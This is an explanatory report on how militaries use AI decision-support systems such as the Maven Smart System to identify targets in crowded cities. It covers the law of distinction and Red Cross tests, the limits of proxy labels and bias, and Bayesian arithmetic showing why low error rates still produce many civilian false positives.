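# Human judgement and AI classification in crowded cities: the risk of misidentification in military intelligence

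## How militaries identify people and places in a city

Targeting is how armed forces decide whom or what to attack, and by what means. Most of it is intelligence work, since somebody has to establish what a building is for or who a person is before a commander can order a strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting.

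Militaries have used computers to help identify people and objects for decades. They have mostly used programs that follow fixed rules, such as those that help air-defence crews spot objects in the sky. Newer systems learn from large volumes of data. An AI decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends possible targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Such systems may mark vehicles in drone video or score people by their phone records.

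Misidentification means treating a civilian or a civilian building as a military target in the mistaken belief that it is one. It differs from collateral damage, in which the attacker identifies the target correctly but also harms civilians nearby. A more precise bomb does not help if the attacker is wrong about the target. Misidentification is easier in cities because fighters and civilians use the same streets, buildings and telephones. Whether AI makes it rarer or more common there is an open question.

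### The legal standard

Under the law of war, the rule of distinction allows forces to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection from attack while doing so. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit harm to civilians.

In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual's guidance on the presumption that people are civilians and added a section on feasible ways to verify that a target is military, according to the announcement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The Pentagon also said that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for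 the law of war, argues that the presumption is more accurately described as an obligation to identify the target as a military objective. On that reading, doubt about who someone is does not give soldiers permission to shoot.

Soldiers carry out this duty through positive identification. A card issued to American ground troops in Iraq in 2003 defined it as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Troops who lacked that certainty were to refer the decision up the chain of command. The definition did not quantify "reasonable". People still hold this duty when they use software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

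### From sensor to decision

In a hypothetical case, a drone over a city films the same white pickup outside an apartment block on four evenings. Satellite images show the block and its yard. An intercepted call places a phone of interest somewhere in the building, and an informant reports that a militia commander eats there. Analysts mark the pickup in the video (detection), give it a category such as "light truck" (labelling), and match it with the other reports by time and place (fusion). Only fusion produces a claim worth acting on, that the commander visits this block in this truck. No camera recorded this, so the claim depends on the links analysts made between sources, any of which can be wrong.

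From here American staff follow the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). An analyst nominates the building, or the man, as a possible target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal information. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target moves to a list of candidates. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Next, a board advised by military lawyers validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force. Staff also keep a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Specialists estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby, planners match weapons to targets, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the resulting list.

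Vetting is the step best placed to catch a mistaken description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use as well as a military one. They also make it optional, because vetting every target would overload the agencies, and the agencies' answers do not bind the commander. Validation determines whether the force may lawfully attack the target as the folder describes it. If the folder says the pickup carries a militia commander, a lawyer can say whether militia commanders are lawful targets, but depends largely on the folder's evidence to know whether he is in the pickup. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a 2016 Pentagon manual that warns in bold type of strategic damage when staff develop a target carelessly.

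All of this takes time. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, and detailed planning usually starts 72 hours before the day of operations, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or change too late to be included in the plan, and staff may have only minutes to work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens during the "fix" step, when operators point sensors at a detection to confirm what it is and its exact location. If the men at the apartment block load something long into the pickup and drive off, a case that analysts were building over days can immediately become a dynamic one.

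The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but acknowledge that analysts may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. To save time, the U.S. Air Force advises commanders to consider running the targeting steps simultaneously, though they must weigh the risk to non-combatants, among other factors. An armed drone shortens the process further because one aircraft can find, pinpoint and strike a target with a much shorter approval process.

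### Detecting, recognising and inferring

People use the word "identify" for very different tasks. Detecting an object means finding it in the sensor data and giving it a category. A computer-vision model does this by comparing patterns in an image with patterns it learned from examples that people had labelled. Its output is a category and a location, such as "light truck" and the truck's position in the image.

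Militaries recognise a known individual by matching a face, voice or phone to someone already on file. Even when the match is correct, the file may be wrong because an earlier analyst listed the person by mistake.

Even without an existing file on someone, an analyst or a program can infer from where they go and whom they call that they are probably a fighter, courier or commander. These inferences often draw on pattern of life, the routine movements and contacts of a person or place, recorded over time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how software can flag someone as a potential target when their routine correlates with the routines of people already under suspicion. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that some systems use contacts to predict a person's links to a terrorist organisation, or even their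 seniority within it.

One example is Skynet, a program of America's National Security Agency. It reportedly searched call and location records from Pakistan's mobile network for the travel and contact habits of couriers for terrorist groups, and gave everyone a score. High scores went to suspected couriers. The scores reportedly informed drone strikes, though Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they were probably only one part of how the agency's customers chose targets. Lavender, the Israeli system used in Gaza, also scores people.

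A distinction in a U.S. Air Force manual explains why this last task is the hardest. Sensors can register a target's physical characteristics, but its functional characteristics, meaning what it does, "most often cannot be directly observed", and reaching a plausible conclusion about them can take speculation and a good deal of reasoning. Under the same manual, operators establish whether a contact is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then its intent where possible. Identifying the type of a tank or fighter jet goes a long way towards showing that it is military, since civilians rarely own either, but a man in jeans has no platform type to identify.

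Even if a model correctly detects the white pickup and an analyst is right about the phone, the conclusion that the driver is a courier can still be false. High accuracy at detecting trucks is therefore not evidence of accuracy at identifying couriers.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system comes from the American programme Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to deal with a glut of drone video. By 2019, the video from the Middle East came to more than 4 million hours, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Thousands of people labelled and sorted the images used to train the first models. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Maven is the name of the whole programme, including the recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the software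 platform on which officers see and use the results. Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reported a $480 million contract under which the Pentagon planned to extend the platform to thousands of users at five major commands.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the system in detail, relying partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, radar, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and documents. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described the platform to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay". It puts on one map what analysts used to collect from separate terminals, sometimes as paper printouts.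 Slides from the U.S. Department of Defense (2024) contrasted it with target lists that staff had kept in Excel and updated by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his people had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each on the screen. A human analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user can then select a detection, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. American forces have used the system this way in the war with Iran and elsewhere.

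For the white pickup, the yellow box would confirm only that there is a vehicle, and an analyst who validates the box has checked only that detection. Identifying the driver depends on the other sources on the map and on someone questioning how well those sources fit together.

CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. CSIS's most striking public measure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. This is a remarkable gain in output per person, but it doesn't measure how often the targets were labelled correctly, and it means that far fewer people look at each one. However, analysts who no longer spend their day fetching data could in principle use that time to examine doubtful cases.

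Large language models, added later, let officers ask the system questions in ordinary English and get back a summary or a suggested course of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, said that the models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. This moves the software from identifying what is in a picture towards suggesting what it means. Anthropic's model, Claude, supplied these functions until at least early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and moved to replace Claude.

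Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. A decision-support system does harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun see the user's ability to challenge or disregard the machine as the main safeguard. This arrangement, in which the system cannot act on a target until a person approves, is usually called a human in the loop.

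The line between systems that support a human decision and systems that act by themselves can blur. The Patriot air-defence missile can be switched between a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it engages by itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues also have reservations about the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps. They argue that having a person in the loop does not guarantee careful judgement.

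### What a dense city changes

A camera that may show one truck and two men on an empty road shows hundreds of people over a market, and the operator has to distinguish the person under observation from everyone else. Buildings and awnings also block the view. The U.S. Air Force warns that if operators lose continuous track of a target, they may have to fix its location again, or even find it again. If a man identified at nine o'clock walks into a stairwell and someone in a similar jacket comes out ten minutes later, the operators have not, strictly speaking, identified the person who came out.

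Clothing rarely helps soldiers tell fighters from civilians. Blank and Guiora, in *Updating the Commander's Toolbox*, judge that identifying legitimate targets becomes "nearly impossible" where fighters blend into the population and apparent civilians sometimes take up arms. In such a war, the lack of a uniform is weak evidence that someone is innocent and no evidence that they are guilty.

Places raise the same difficulty. *Extending Positive Identification from Persons to Places* (Blank, 2013) applies the standard of positive identification to buildings and sites, with examples such as the "rocket villages" of southern Lebanon. An apartment block may have a shop on the ground floor, a militia office above it and families on every other storey. A no-strike list covers a well-known hospital, but it covers a clinic that opened last month in a flat only if someone has reported it. AI might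 help here. Blanchard and Bruun note proposals to use it to map critical infrastructure and so improve estimates of civilian harm, and software that counts vehicles can also count people near an aim point.

Analysts often treat a phone as a proxy for its owner and a vehicle as a proxy for its driver, but several people in a crowded household may share one handset, and cousins may borrow the truck. In the invented case, the intercepted call came from a phone in the building. That phone could have been the commander's own, or one he used on Tuesday and his sister used for the rest of the week.

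## What a classifier can and cannot infer about a person

A classifier is a program that assigns a set of measurements to a category, usually with a score for how well they fit. Critics of AI targeting argue that no classifier can reliably separate fighters from civilians in a crowd. They start from the law, under which whether a force may attack a person depends on that person's role in an armed group, or on what they are doing at that moment and for which side. No sensor records this directly, so a model has to infer it from things that tend to accompany it, using examples that earlier analysts labelled. In a city, civilians do most of the same things as fighters, and an operator cannot tell from the screen whether an inference is wrong.

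Most of this is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that the limit is specific to algorithms, because human analysts work from the same recordings.

### The Red Cross tests

In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC said that members of an organised armed group in a civil war lose their protection from attack for as long as they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. People who plan or command attacks have this role. So does someone who has joined the group, trained and carried equipment for attacks, even before their first one. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight, as do people who make or smuggle weapons outside a specific operation. The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as proof of membership because they invite error and abuse.

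For everyone else, the guidance sets three tests of direct participation, and an act must meet all of them:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the harm follows in one causal step, or the act is an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes it.
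- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict by harming another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly meets all three tests for direct participation in hostilities. One who drives it from a factory to a port does not, although the truck is still a lawful target. A thief who steals army equipment for his own use fails the third test, because the theft is not designed to help one side against the other.

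Some data could bear on each of these questions, but they leave different things open.

| Test | Data that could help | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous combat function | Uniforms, certain weapons, repeated attacks on video, intercepted orders | Whether he still has the role, and whether he fights or keeps the accounts |
| Threshold of harm | Video of a weapon, a message giving troop positions | Whether the object is a weapon, and what harm is likely |
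| Direct causation | Time, place, his part in a sequence of events | Whether the cargo is for tonight's attack or for a warehouse |
| Belligerent nexus | Messages, choice of victim, links to one side's plans | Whether the violence is part of the war, a crime, a feud or self-defence |

Imagery helps most with the harm test. For belligerent nexus, the useful evidence is more often language, such as an order or a conversation. Soldiers still do not have to work out a person's private motives. The ICRC separates these from the purpose of the act, and tells forces to judge purpose from circumstances they can verify. A person's state of mind matters only in extreme cases, such as that of a driver who keeps his protection because he does not know that his car contains a bomb.

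Timing is harder for a scoring system to handle, because a civilian regains protection when the hostile act ends. The ICRC warns that even if someone has repeatedly taken part in hostilities, this does not reliably predict what they will do next. A score compiled from months of records may fairly summarise a person's past, but to justify an attack today, the force still needs evidence of a continuing combat role or of a hostile act under way.

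The ICRC does not attach a percentage to the presumption that people are civilians. The certainty required depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to either side.

Lawyers also disagree about the tests for direct participation in hostilities. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. Experts consulted by the ICRC could not agree whether building improvised bombs can ever count as direct participation. Two people labelling training data could therefore have all the relevant facts about a bomb-maker and still label him differently.

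### Proxies and labels

No database records a person's true legal status, so developers use proxies, or measurable stand-ins. Suppose they have phone and travel records for 10,000 people, 500 of whom intelligence officers have listed as fighters. Training adjusts the model until it gives high scores to the 500 and low scores to the rest. The model then scores a new person by how closely his records resemble those of the 500. At best, his score estimates the chance that the officers would have listed him, which equals the chance that he is a fighter only if the list is right.

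In a presentation, Edwin Tse of the defence company Northrop Grumman argued for using movement as a proxy where friend and enemy look alike. He wrote that "it is by their actions that enemies are visible", and that patterns of change give the context for intent. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, quotes Tse and disagrees with him in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). She argues that analysts first reduce activity to movement, and then movement to changes between video frames. Software can process these changes easily, but by then most of what the activity meant to the people doing it has been lost.

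A person's contacts can also have innocent explanations. In Inkstick's *A tale of an Afghan airstrike*, a man in Afghanistan's Helmand province said he had been suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda because he regularly phoned relatives in Pakistan. The reporter could not corroborate his account, but phoning relatives abroad is ordinary. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, warned in 2024 that software could treat someone as a target because he went to the same school as a fighter or shares an acquaintance with one. Israel's Lavender reportedly uses frequent changes of address as an input, but these are also common among displaced families.

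People relied on crude proxies before they used models. Under American strike criteria in Afghanistan, using or even touching a two-way radio could be enough to make someone a target, according to Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*. A model trained on the resulting decisions would learn to treat radios as a sign of a fighter, and it would correctly predict who was targeted, whether or not those people were fighters.

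Image labels can also include information that the image doesn't show. For Project Maven's first training set, people sorted 150,000 images by hand into 38 categories. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) notes that one reported category was "ISIS pickup truck". A picture can show a pickup truck, but it takes other evidence to know that the truck belongs to Islamic State. A model trained on that label will identify trucks by whatever the labelled ones happened to have in common, such as their colour or the roads they were on.

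Engineers train a model on labels they treat as correct, called "ground truth", and test it on labelled examples they held back. If 100 of the 500 listed fighters are really taxi drivers and phone repairers whom fighters often call, the model learns to give high scores to people like them, and the test counts each of those scores as a success. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a mistake that all the analysts share does not.

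In most commercial uses of a classifier, someone eventually complains about a mistake. A bank that blocks a legitimate payment, for example, hears from the customer and can correct its record. A man killed by mistake cannot complain, and his family may have no way to reach the people who keep the record. The journalist Azmat Khan and her team examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018 and, as *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* recounts, found repeated failures to investigate on the ground.

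Suchman cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 3,341 people killed in drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau identified 190 as children, 534 as other civilians and 52 as high-value targets. The remaining 2,565, or 76.7 per cent, are listed only as "other". Most of these deaths therefore could not serve as reliable examples of either civilians or fighters. The label "other" does not establish that the dead were civilians or show how the American military recorded them. Where a force records the dead as fighters unless someone proves otherwise, each mistaken strike adds a false example that appears to confirm the original suspicion.

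### A man digging by a road at night

In a hypothetical case, a drone's thermal camera shows a man kneeling beside a road in the suburbs of a besieged city at two in the morning. He digs for ten minutes, lowers something into the hole, covers it and walks away. Software could plausibly detect the man, label the activity as digging and mark the disturbed soil.

Ten minutes of video of a man digging near a road at night can look much the same whether he is planting a bomb or reconnecting his street to a broken water main, which he may do at night because snipers watch the road by day. The video could also show him burying a dead animal, or his family's valuables before they flee.

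A local resident could probably narrow down why the hole was dug. Neighbours know whether the taps have run dry and who mends the pipes, and the water company has a map of the main. In the morning, residents would keep their children away from the spot if they had heard about a bomb, but might queue there with buckets if they had a new water connection. Soldiers could also close the road and send a bomb-disposal team to inspect the hole.

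Software could use part of this knowledge, for instance by checking the man's position against the map of the main or by watching the morning traffic. But someone has to have recorded the map and made it available, and the software has to wait until morning to observe the traffic. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) argues more generally that observers can assess pattern of life only as fast as civilians live it. It argues that faster processing of old footage would not have helped in Kabul in August 2021, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved.

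If it was a bomb, the ICRC counts planting it as direct participation in hostilities, but not assembling or storing it in a workshop. If the man meant it for a rival smuggler, the act may have no link to the conflict. If gunmen forced him to plant it, he may still have lost his protection from attack. Once he has returned to ordinary life, he is protected again unless he has a continuous combat function. Evidence that he planted the bomb is therefore not enough to justify attacking him later at home.

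A model trained to recognise bomb-planting would need earlier clips with that label. If analysts had labelled them from the video alone, and nobody had checked the holes for bombs, the model's score would mostly reflect how those analysts tended to guess.

### Claims of accuracy and sources of bias

Suchman's central complaint is that official claims of accuracy blur the difference between hitting a target and choosing the right one. She compares this with a 1980s argument about missile defence, which held that engineers could verify that a system met its specification without knowing whether the specification suited the world it would operate in. By the same reasoning, a classifier that matches 99 per cent of its labels has met its specification, but the labels may still be wrong.

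She also argues that organisations partly create the categories they use, such as "militant". One of her examples is Jon Lindsay's account of a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. The force had a mandate to produce targets, and its targeting reinforced a narrow view of the province in which there were always more targets to find. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, extends the criticism to decisions based on past data that has lost its context.

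From this, Suchman concludes that the idea of specifying such situations algorithmically is "indefensible" and that the problem has no technological solution. Her evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because it does not compare an algorithm with an analyst on the same cases. Much of it concerns strikes that people planned and approved, and it gives good reason to distrust both official claims of precision and the labels such operations produce. She argues more persuasively that automated systems depend on the same knowledge practices whose failures are supposed to justify automation. A model that learns from an organisation's files will tend to reproduce the organisation's assumptions.

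Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, trace those assumptions through a system's data, design and use. Some are already in the data, such as a belief that devout Muslims are likely to be extremists. Developers may add others by choosing categories that are too crude, or by using so few examples of a group that the model recognises its members poorly. Once the system is in use, its output can reinforce its bias. If it repeatedly flags men of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and nobody corrects it, it may come to classify everyone who fits that description as a threat. The extra surveillance that follows would also find more contacts and apparent suspects there than in places nobody is watching.

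Bode and Bhila warn that without a review after each use, biased results become data for later decisions. A review could interrupt this if it compared the system's output with what investigators later learned. Bode and Bhila also cite research in which people kept reproducing a system's bias after they had stopped using it.

Sex can be an informative proxy for membership in an armed group, but it is a poor basis for an attack. Where a group recruits only men, a model will correctly associate being male with a higher probability of membership, but about half of civilians are male too. Viveros Álvarez fears that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. Biometric Update's *In a military context, bias in AI reflects the decisions of its makers* reports that Ingvild Bode has warned of similar errors based on age and skin tone. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken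 to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that because of bias, civilians may register as threats or be "not seen at all". Failing to detect civilians matters when software is estimating how many people a strike would endanger.

These accounts describe plausible mechanisms, mostly with hypothetical military examples, but do not measure how often the errors occur. This is partly because of secrecy. Bode and Bhila point out that outsiders cannot inspect the data sets. A more balanced data set might not be enough to prevent the errors. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) considers bias as much a social problem as a technical one. A balanced set of faces, for example, would not correct a rule that treats radios as proof of membership.

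### The case for machine inference

Humans cannot see legal status either. An analyst watching the man by the road works from the same pixels as the software, and also relies on proxies and examples from earlier cases. If a machine could not infer status because the image does not show it, people could not infer it either. The ICRC asks forces to use information that is practically available and reasonably reliable, and an analyst might meet that standard with or without software. People also see what they expect to see. In the Kabul strike, they mistook a laptop bag for a threat, according to an interview broadcast by SDPB (2022).

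Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who launched Project Maven, said in 2021 that misidentification was the biggest cause of unintended attacks. He described the idea that AI would improve target identification as a hypothesis still to be proven, and argued that there was a moral duty to pursue it. Neither the law nor the nature of a crowd makes that hypothesis false.

The main reason to take it seriously is that software can combine far more sources than a person can read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir platform, MetaConstellation, which can draw on sources such as acoustic sensors and social media posts. In the case of the man by the road, such a platform might find the water company's repair notice or a neighbour's post about dry taps, which an analyst with twenty minutes and six screens would probably miss. Stewart and Hinds,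 both of the ICRC, accept that collecting this kind of information faster and more widely could help people make decisions that reduce the risk to civilians.

Newer multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, weaken some of the older objections. Viveros Álvarez worries that if fighters misuse one school bus, a system may begin to treat every school bus as a military objective. That fear is reasonable for a narrow image classifier, but a model that can also read the incident report has the information to connect the misuse with one bus on one day. It could also list innocent explanations for someone digging and propose checks to tell them apart. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. A face-recognition system may fail on certain faces, whereas a system that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech may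 flag a harmless local expression because its developers did not know the dialect.

Under the presumption of civilian protection, an attack requires enough evidence that a person is a lawful target, but a reasonable doubt may be enough to stop it. Software could therefore also be used to find reasons for doubt. A model that could never prove that a man is a bomber might still find a repair notice indicating that he is a plumber. Stewart and Hinds mention proposals for tools that alert forces to the presence of civilians or recognise protective emblems. Such tools would be easier to defend than a threat score, but only if operators did not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no civilians were there.

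More sources do not always mean more independent evidence. A phone record, an informant's report and a place on a watch list can all come from the same mistaken tip. Stewart and Hinds describe how a small flaw in one algorithm's output can skew a second algorithm and then a third, until it is nearly impossible to find where the error began. A language model can turn such material into a coherent story that may be more convincing than the evidence warrants.

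### Limits of principle and limits of practice

If a plumber and a bomber leave exactly the same trace in the available data, no algorithm or analyst can use that data to tell them apart. More computing power does not help, because identical data gives no basis for different answers. New information from another sensor, longer observation or a conversation with a neighbour can help.

A classifier is also limited in what it can infer about a person's future conduct. A man who fought last month may have left the group this morning, and no number of older records can rule that out. Analysts have the same problem, but they may be more aware of it than someone who sees only the classifier's score.

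The last limit of principle is that people have to make the legal judgement. They must decide how much doubt is too much and which reading of the direct-participation tests to apply. Developers can build a chosen answer into software, but they cannot derive that answer from the data. Where lawyers disagree about whether the bomb-maker is directly participating in hostilities, a model's accuracy rate has no meaning until someone specifies which rule it is measured against.

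Most of the other failings are practical. They include unverified labels, too few examples, unfamiliar dialects, old footage and the over-surveillance of certain neighbourhoods. Better data, newer models and investigations after strikes could reduce all of them. Some will be hard to fix in wartime, because the people with the best local knowledge may have fled or may not trust the force asking for their help. Although these problems do not show that algorithms are inherently unable to analyse a crowd, they are strong reasons to reject a threat score as sufficient evidence for positive identification.

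The lack of verified labels is also a problem for those who expect AI to do better than people, because testing Work's hypothesis requires cases in which someone has independently established who was a fighter. If the labels come from analysts instead, a model may match them by repeating the analysts' mistakes, and it will appear wrong even when it correctly disagrees.

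## Why small error rates produce many false targets in a large population

Even if a force had verified labels and knew exactly how often its system made each kind of mistake, a commander would not know how likely a flagged person is to be a fighter. That also depends on what share of the people the system scored are fighters. Where fighters are rare, a good system can still flag more civilians than fighters.

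### Bayes' rule in a city of a million

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of the population who really are fighters. The detection rate is the share of fighters whom the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of civilians whom it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them into precision, the share of flagged people who really are fighters:

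Precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 10,000 are fighters, a base rate of 1 per cent. A system that finds 90 per cent of the fighters flags 9,000 of them. With a false positive rate of only 1 per cent, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. More than half of the 18,900 people flagged are therefore civilians, and the system's precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is about 48 per cent.

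To reach 90 per cent precision while still finding 9,000 fighters, the system could flag no more than 1,000 civilians. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what it was.

A combat zone that most civilians have fled might hold 5,000 civilians and 5,000 fighters. The same system would flag 4,500 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians there, so its precision would be about 99 per cent. If a force tested the system there and then moved it to the city, its precision would fall by half, even though the software had not changed.

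*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) also writes the rule in terms of odds, which makes the reason easier to see. The system is 90 times as likely to flag a given fighter as a given civilian, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 90. In the combat zone, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 90 to 1. In the city, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 90 to 99. People who look at the factor of 90 and forget the starting odds commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

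Doctors make this mistake too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Doctors asked for that last figure have often given the detection rate instead.

A low base rate is not much of a problem if the false positive rate is far lower. Pollanen gives the example of DNA matching, where an innocent person's standard profile has around a one in a trillion chance of matching. A search of a million profiles will almost never produce a coincidental match. The lowest false positive rate in the American documents on Skynet, discussed below, is about 80 million times higher.

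### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Overall accuracy is the share of the system's verdicts that are right. In the city, the system correctly classifies 9,000 fighters and 980,100 civilians, which makes it 98.9 per cent accurate. A system that never flagged anybody would score 99 per cent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system finds something rare.

An official who calls a system "90 per cent accurate" could mean that it classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians correctly. In the city, it would then flag 9,000 fighters and 99,000 civilians, and about 8 per cent of the flags would be right. But the official could also mean that 90 per cent of the flags are right, in which case the list would contain only 1,000 civilians alongside the 9,000 fighters. Anyone citing the 10 per cent error reported for Lavender has to establish which meaning applies.

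Specialists also confuse the share of civilians wrongly flagged with the share of flagged people who are civilians. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets. But in a later example, where 99 per cent of the people who fit a profile are real targets, he gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is a share of the people flagged. In the city, wrongly flagging 1 per cent of civilians puts 9,900 of them on the list, whereas if 1 per cent of the people flagged are civilians, the list contains about 90.

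### Moving the threshold

Someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a flag, and this threshold determines both error rates. The figures below are invented but follow the usual pattern for a single model in the same city.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (finds 50%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 5,000 | 495 | 91% |
| Middle (finds 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
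| Loose (finds 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9,800 | 49,500 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from strict to middle adds between two and three civilians for each extra fighter, and lowering it from middle to loose adds about 50. A force under pressure to produce more targets can always get them this way, but a much higher proportion of the added names will be civilians than in the list as a whole.

Wolf treats the choice of threshold as one of the precautions that the law requires. In his view, a commander has to estimate how many civilians a stricter threshold would spare and how many real targets it would miss, then weigh the two. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Neither source gives a numerical threshold, and neither does the "reasonable certainty"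 standard for positive identification.

A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter only if someone has confirmed that about 80 per cent of people with that score were fighters. Even then, the figure holds only for populations with a similar proportion of fighters.

### Many weak signals

A system that requires many suspicious signs at the same time can still flag many innocent people. Pollanen gives the example of a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or numbers called, where an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. However, if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, false flags become much more likely. An innocent person matches five on average, and about one in 4,400 matches 15 or more. In a city of a million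 innocent people, that is about 226 false flags.

Some people match more attributes for innocent reasons. A taxi driver, for example, may pass more places of interest than a shopkeeper. If his chance of matching each attribute is 1 per cent and the shopkeeper's is 0.5 per cent, the same formula gives him an 8 per cent chance of a false flag, roughly 370 times the shopkeeper's. Pollanen concludes that unequal surveillance produces unequal error even if the classifier is unbiased.

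Attributes also tend to be correlated. Someone who visits one street usually visits the next one, so the second match adds little evidence. Pollanen estimates that 10,000 monitored locations in a city might amount to only about 64 independent ones, and a year of daily observations to about six. He acknowledges that these figures are approximate, but it is well established that correlated attributes make high match counts more common among innocent people.

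Pollanen goes too far in saying that failure becomes inevitable beyond a certain scale, because much of the analysis defines failure as being likely to flag even one innocent person. Whether 226 false flags are a lot depends on how many fighters there are to find. If the system also found 9,000 fighters, its precision would be about 98 per cent. If there were only ten fighters and it found nine, its precision would be about 4 per cent.

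### The arithmetic of review

In a decision-support system, a person has to check the 18,900 flags before anyone can act on them. Suppose the reviewer removes 80 per cent of the false flags but also mistakenly removes 10 per cent of the true ones. That leaves 1,980 civilians and 8,100 fighters. Precision rises from 48 to about 80 per cent, but about one in five approved targets is still a civilian.

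Another reviewer approves 95 per cent of flags, whether they are right or wrong. This leaves 9,405 civilians and 8,550 fighters, so precision is unchanged. Deleting 945 names at random would have had the same effect, although the rejections might look like diligence in a log. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is useful. A reviewer improves precision only by rejecting civilians at a higher rate than fighters, and experiments are needed to measure how far real reviewers do this.

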